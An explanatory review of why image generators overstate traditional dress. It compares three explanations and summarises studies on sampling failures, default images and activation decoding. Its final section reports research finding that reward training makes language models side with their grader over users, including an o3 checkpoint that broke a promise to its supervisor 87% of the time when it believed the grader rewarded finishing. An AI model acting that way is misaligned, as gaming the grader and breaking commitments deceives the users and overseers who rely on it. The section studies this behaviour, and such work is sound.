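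According to the scorer explanation, users' wishes affect tuning only as far as the scorer measures them, so a model could draw robes even if every user preferred jeans. The scorers that Alsudais tested rated traditional dress higher when the prompt named a country, and training on an ideal matching score has the same form of target as guidance. Training makes high-scoring pictures more likely whether or not the model represents the scorer.

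The sampling-and-data explanation makes the fewest assumptions. Either selective captions or guidance alone can exaggerate traditional dress, so the explanation doesn't require the model to represent users or scorers.

All three explanations could be partly true. Captions record what people thought worth mentioning, so a model that only copies captioned pictures will still reproduce some of the way people communicate. The communication explanation is the stronger claim that the model adjusts its pictures to what the user wants.

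### What would tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions when one part of the situation changes.

| Change | Communication | Scorer | Sampling and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an ordinary or atypical person | Costumes mostly disappear | Costumes disappear as far as the scorer checks for this | Costumes disappear as far as captions described such people |
| The scorer changes but the users don't | Little change | Pictures follow the new scorer | Little change |
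| Guidance is off | Exaggeration remains | Exaggeration remains after reward training, but not in the base model | Costumes fall to their share in the captioned pictures |
| The prompt names a neighbouring country for comparison | Cues change to separate the two countries | Cues change if the scorer makes this comparison | Little change, because guidance still compares with images in general |

Each prediction assumes a single explanation, but a real system could combine them, for example by learning a preference for recognisable pictures from captions and then strengthening it through guidance. The comparison in the last row, which nobody appears to have tested, is especially useful because it separates an illustrator who adapts to the situation from a sampler with a fixed formula. An illustrator drawing an Egyptian next to a Moroccan would choose clothes that distinguish the two, even if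 both kinds of clothing were equally unusual elsewhere.

Models' responses to requests for atypical people count against the communication explanation. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image was much worse at following these requests than requests for the stereotype. It drew a man every time for "a woman mover", which a model that had correctly inferred what the user wanted should not do. *ViSAGe* (2024) calls this tendency "stereotypical pull". It tests whether the default pictures of 135 identity groups, with 15 images per prompt, look more like pictures from stereotyped prompts than those from non-stereotyped ones.

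The communication explanation could still hold if the model encodes the request but can't draw what it describes. This has some support, because explicit requests did make the stereotype much less common. But the sampling-and-data explanation predicts the same partial success if captions seldom described the kind of people requested. The failures therefore show that the model doesn't reliably act on users' wishes, though it may do so imperfectly.

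Users' expectations are the best evidence for the communication explanation. The people Barve and colleagues interviewed often found stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined, which could lead a model that had learned their expectations to exaggerate. But they didn't choose those pictures more often, and people don't always want the picture they expect. *I don't see myself represented here at all* found a mismatch between users' expectations and a generator's typical output. It had users sort Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "Person" by how well they matched expectations. Seventy-four users ranked the picture with the third-highest similarity to the rest of the output, and 55 of them put it in row seven or eight, far from what they expected.

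In Cai and colleagues' experiment, reversing the labels used to train the scorer, a reward model, was enough to change the share of men in the generated videos. The users had not changed, so this is strong evidence that a scorer can override whatever the video generator had learned about them. But the experiment measured gender, not exaggerated features, so it shows only that the scorer explanation is possible for costumes.

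In *Stay Fair!*, changing only the guidance scale changed the share of women in the pictures, an effect that users' wishes can't explain. The skew that remained at every scale could come from captions, a scorer or a learned preference. The sampling-and-data explanation has the most direct support, but it has not been tested on its own with the feature that matters most here, a costume that few people in a country wear.

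### Models that can describe what they cannot sample

A tuned model that nearly always draws robes may still contain information about how rare they are. A study of language models shows how much a model's outputs can differ from what it can describe.

Researchers who use a language model in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling, assume that each reply is a random draw from the answers a given kind of person might give. To test this, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, made 200 separate calls telling GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected its answers, but it didn't give them in the requested proportions. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it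 gave 42 in 78% of calls.

They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual and intended shares:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A score of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Always answering A when the target is A 70% of the time scores 0.30. Across five targets, the average error was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, including reminders, examples and step-by-step procedures, left the average error at 0.43 or higher. One procedure told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer, but the numbers it picked weren't random either.

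The error fell to 0.03 when the model gave a list of 20 answers, or the probabilities themselves, in a single call. The model produced nearly the same sequence each time, so it was constructing a list with the right proportions rather than making 20 independent draws.

The prompt had already stated the correct proportions, so describing them required little more than repeating them, which makes this contrast less surprising. A second test, on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, is more informative because the model had to supply the proportions itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, and the pooled answers had an error of 0.46. Asking it once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22. Matching the simulated people to the actual respondents gave an error of 0.48, so the choice of people was not the problem. In a separate check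 of 100 combinations of person and question, each run 50 times, 57 produced the same answer every time.

The model's descriptions were still far from perfect. Asking for a distribution is also nearly the same as verbalized sampling, which scored 0.23 on the same questions. The study's main contribution is to trace the failure through training.

| Model | Average error when sampling |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.19 |
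| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.54 |

In every pair, the tuned model did worse than the base model. The base models received three examples and the tuned ones a chat prompt, so the difference in prompts may have affected the results. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from tuning. The error rose as they added more. Further training of Qwen2.5 on ordinary text and code, without instructions, did not increase the error. The Llama base model could already describe a distribution, so tuning did not create that ability.

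### What surviving knowledge means for image models

If image models behave similarly, their pictures are a poor guide to what they have learned. A generator that puts robes in nine out of ten pictures might still encode the fact that robes are rare. This is consistent with the communication explanation, since a cooperative illustrator also knows that most Egyptians don't wear robes, but it doesn't favour that explanation. The users in these experiments asked for a 70/30 split and did not get it, so knowledge that survived tuning did not make the models do what users wanted.

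The evidence for the scorer explanation is mixed. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after training on automatically checked rewards. About two fifths of the increase came before any preferences or rewards. Mistral's error more than doubled even though its tuning reportedly used only example answers. Scorers therefore can't be the whole cause of this failure, though rewarding one answer at a time may make it worse. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, because a model scored on individual answers does best by repeating the single best one.

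The base models provide the strongest evidence for the sampling-and-data explanation. All three failed on both targets with five options, so tuning amplified an existing weakness. An image model could likewise have the right information but lose it during sampling, with no scorer involved.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to images. The most important is that when one answer was meant to be more frequent than the others, the language models usually settled on it. A generator that did this for the invented country would put everyone in ordinary clothes, which narrows the range of clothing but is the opposite of overshoot. The result could help explain why generators asked for diversity often replace one uniform default with another, but not why they replace jeans with robes.

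Image models also get their variety from a different source than language models do. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software uses them to pick one at random. Tuning made GPT-4o's probabilities so lopsided that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature, which controls randomness, of about 17, when the maximum is 2. A diffusion model's variety comes from its starting noise, so any loss of variety has to arise in a different way.

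A diffusion model also can't describe a distribution in words. Its text encoder or prompt rewriter might be able to, but these are separate networks, and the image network may not have access to what they encode. A system that produces both text and pictures would allow a fairer test. Researchers could ask it what share of people in a country wear traditional dress while playing soccer, and what share users would expect to see, then generate 200 pictures in separate sessions. If the share of pictures showing traditional dress matched what the system said users expect rather than its estimate of the real share, that would support the communication explanation, especially if the share also changed when the prompt described a user with different expectations.

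### Default images for unknown words

A prompt containing only an unknown word gives a model no category to exaggerate. To study what Midjourney draws in such cases, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave it 130 short prompts, including invented names, misspellings, web addresses and words from Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts often led to similar pictures, which the researchers call default images. They found ten recurring images, including a woman with a bird on her head. Most of the people were women, and birds, clouds and trees were also common.

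The contrast rule predicts roughly this result. When a prompt gives no information about the picture, p(x|c) equals p(x), so their ratio is 1 and guidance has nothing to strengthen. The model then draws what it would draw without a prompt. The large number of women is also consistent with the dividing lines above 50% in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, though those are different models.

However, Simonen and colleagues used the same random seed, and so the same starting noise, for all 130 prompts. If the words had little effect, the pictures were almost certain to be similar. When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs. They also searched 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts, mostly with random seeds. About 5% belonged to clusters of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts, but none of the ten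 images from the first experiment were among them. These clusters are better evidence that default images occur in ordinary use, although some of the prompts may have been vague rather than made up of terms the model hadn't learned.

The paper compares default images to a form of communication in which a speaker gives a cue and a listener works out the meaning. The comparison fits the viewer better than the model. A cooperative speaker would say when they did not understand a word, but a default image looks as finished as any other picture. Midjourney cannot ask questions, so the lack of such a signal is only weak evidence against the communication explanation. Simonen and colleagues recommend that interfaces show which words the model could not interpret.

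They also showed 48 people four pictures and asked how satisfied they would be with each, given its prompt. For one, the researchers had secretly replaced "raven" with a made-up word before generating the picture. It still averaged 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for a different picture made from its full prompt. Two pictures with more obvious mismatches scored 2.6 and 2.4. Each condition had only one picture, so the scores partly reflect the pictures themselves. But the raven example shows that people can be satisfied even when the model never received the word they cared about, so satisfaction is poor evidence that a model has understood a request.

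### Reading a model's activations in words

Researchers can also examine an image model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it generates a picture. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The training data came from 500,000 generations and included about 2.5 million questions with answers. Some questions were about details in the prompt, and others were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a hat.

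After six of the 28 sampling steps, the trained language model, given the activations, answered 66.6% of the questions about open details correctly. A vision-language model given the picture predicted at that step answered 43.5% correctly. The trained language model scored 35.9% from the questions alone, so a good part of the 66.6% could be guesswork. The rest must come from information about the particular picture.

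Activations therefore contain information about many defaults before those details are visible. This evidence is stronger than the bearded face in Dehdashtian and colleagues' first-step prediction, which may have been only an average. The language model's answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were fairly accurate by step six, while its accuracy on clothing, hair and colour rose more as sampling continued. That later rise doesn't prove that the image model determines clothing late, since the language model might fail to decode it earlier.

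The method can also change pictures. Yamamoto and colleagues trained small adjustments to the image model that made the language model more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "watercolour". With a strict limit on how much the picture could change, this produced the desired attribute 41% of the time, compared with 17% for an existing method. They also ranked the image model's 1,375 components by how much each contributed to an attribute. Replacing the outputs of the top 32 with those from another generation changed the attribute in 86% of cases, compared with about 13% for 32 random components. The activations therefore influence the result as well as predict it. But the study used only one image model, and people did not check the language models' judgments of the answers and pictures.

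An activation that predicts a robe doesn't show why the robe appears. It could come from captions, a scorer or something the model has learned about users. Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by using the method to compare activations for "an Egyptian person" and "an Egyptian person, dressed as most people there dress". If the model registered the second request but still drew a robe, the activations might show ordinary clothes at first and a robe later. Comparing the same model with and without guidance would then show whether guidance caused the switch. Asking the trained language model what the user wants would be less useful, because it learned only to answer questions about pictures.

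### Setting the grader against the users

The communication and scorer explanations usually predict the same behaviour, because developers try to build scorers that reward what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) rewards, so being trained on a grader's scores does not by itself make a model reward-seeking.

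Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that stated as fact what graders or users prefer. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so that the fine-tuned model could not simply imitate the behaviour. Telling a model directly what its grader wants does not work well, since capable models may recognise the statement as a test.

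At first, they changed beliefs about only one party at a time. This failed because a model that learned that the grader liked some coding style could infer that users liked it too. They then gave the parties opposite preferences and trained two copies of each model. In one copy, the grader prefers a feature f and users prefer the alternative, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The gap is

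R(grader prefers f) − R(users prefer f)

where R is how often each copy uses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The features were harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code, so neither choice was better for the task.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users gave slightly negative results against the grader, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

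They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law all grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. A separate experiment set the grader against OpenAI's leadership on honesty. A late version of o3 broke a promise to its supervisor 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

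This is good evidence that reward training can make a language model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about its grader, and so that such a tendency is possible. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The documents about one party could also have been more convincing than those about another, though that would not explain why the gap grew during training.

An image version would need a generator that can acquire beliefs from text. A model that uses the same weights for text and images might be able to learn from a memo what its scorer prefers, but a diffusion network trained on captioned pictures has no obvious way to do so. If a separate language model rewrote the prompts, researchers would have to turn it off or treat the result as a test of the rewriter. They would also need copies of the generator from before and after reward training, run at the same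 guidance scale.

The experiment should begin with a neutral feature that is easy to count, such as whether a cup's handle points left or right. One copy of the model would learn from documents without pictures that users prefer left-pointing handles and that the scorer gives right-pointing ones higher scores. The other copy would learn the reverse. Text questions could confirm that both copies had learned this. It would make sense to repeat the test with traditional and ordinary clothes only after that, because existing associations with clothes are much stronger.

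If the cups followed users' supposed preferences, the model would have the ability that the communication explanation requires. If they followed the scorer's, and did so more after reward training, the model would be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change the model's behaviour for technical reasons. It would also leave open the simpler form of the scorer explanation, in which rewards shape the pictures without the model representing the scorer. Testing that form requires changing the rewards themselves, as Cai and colleagues did for gender.
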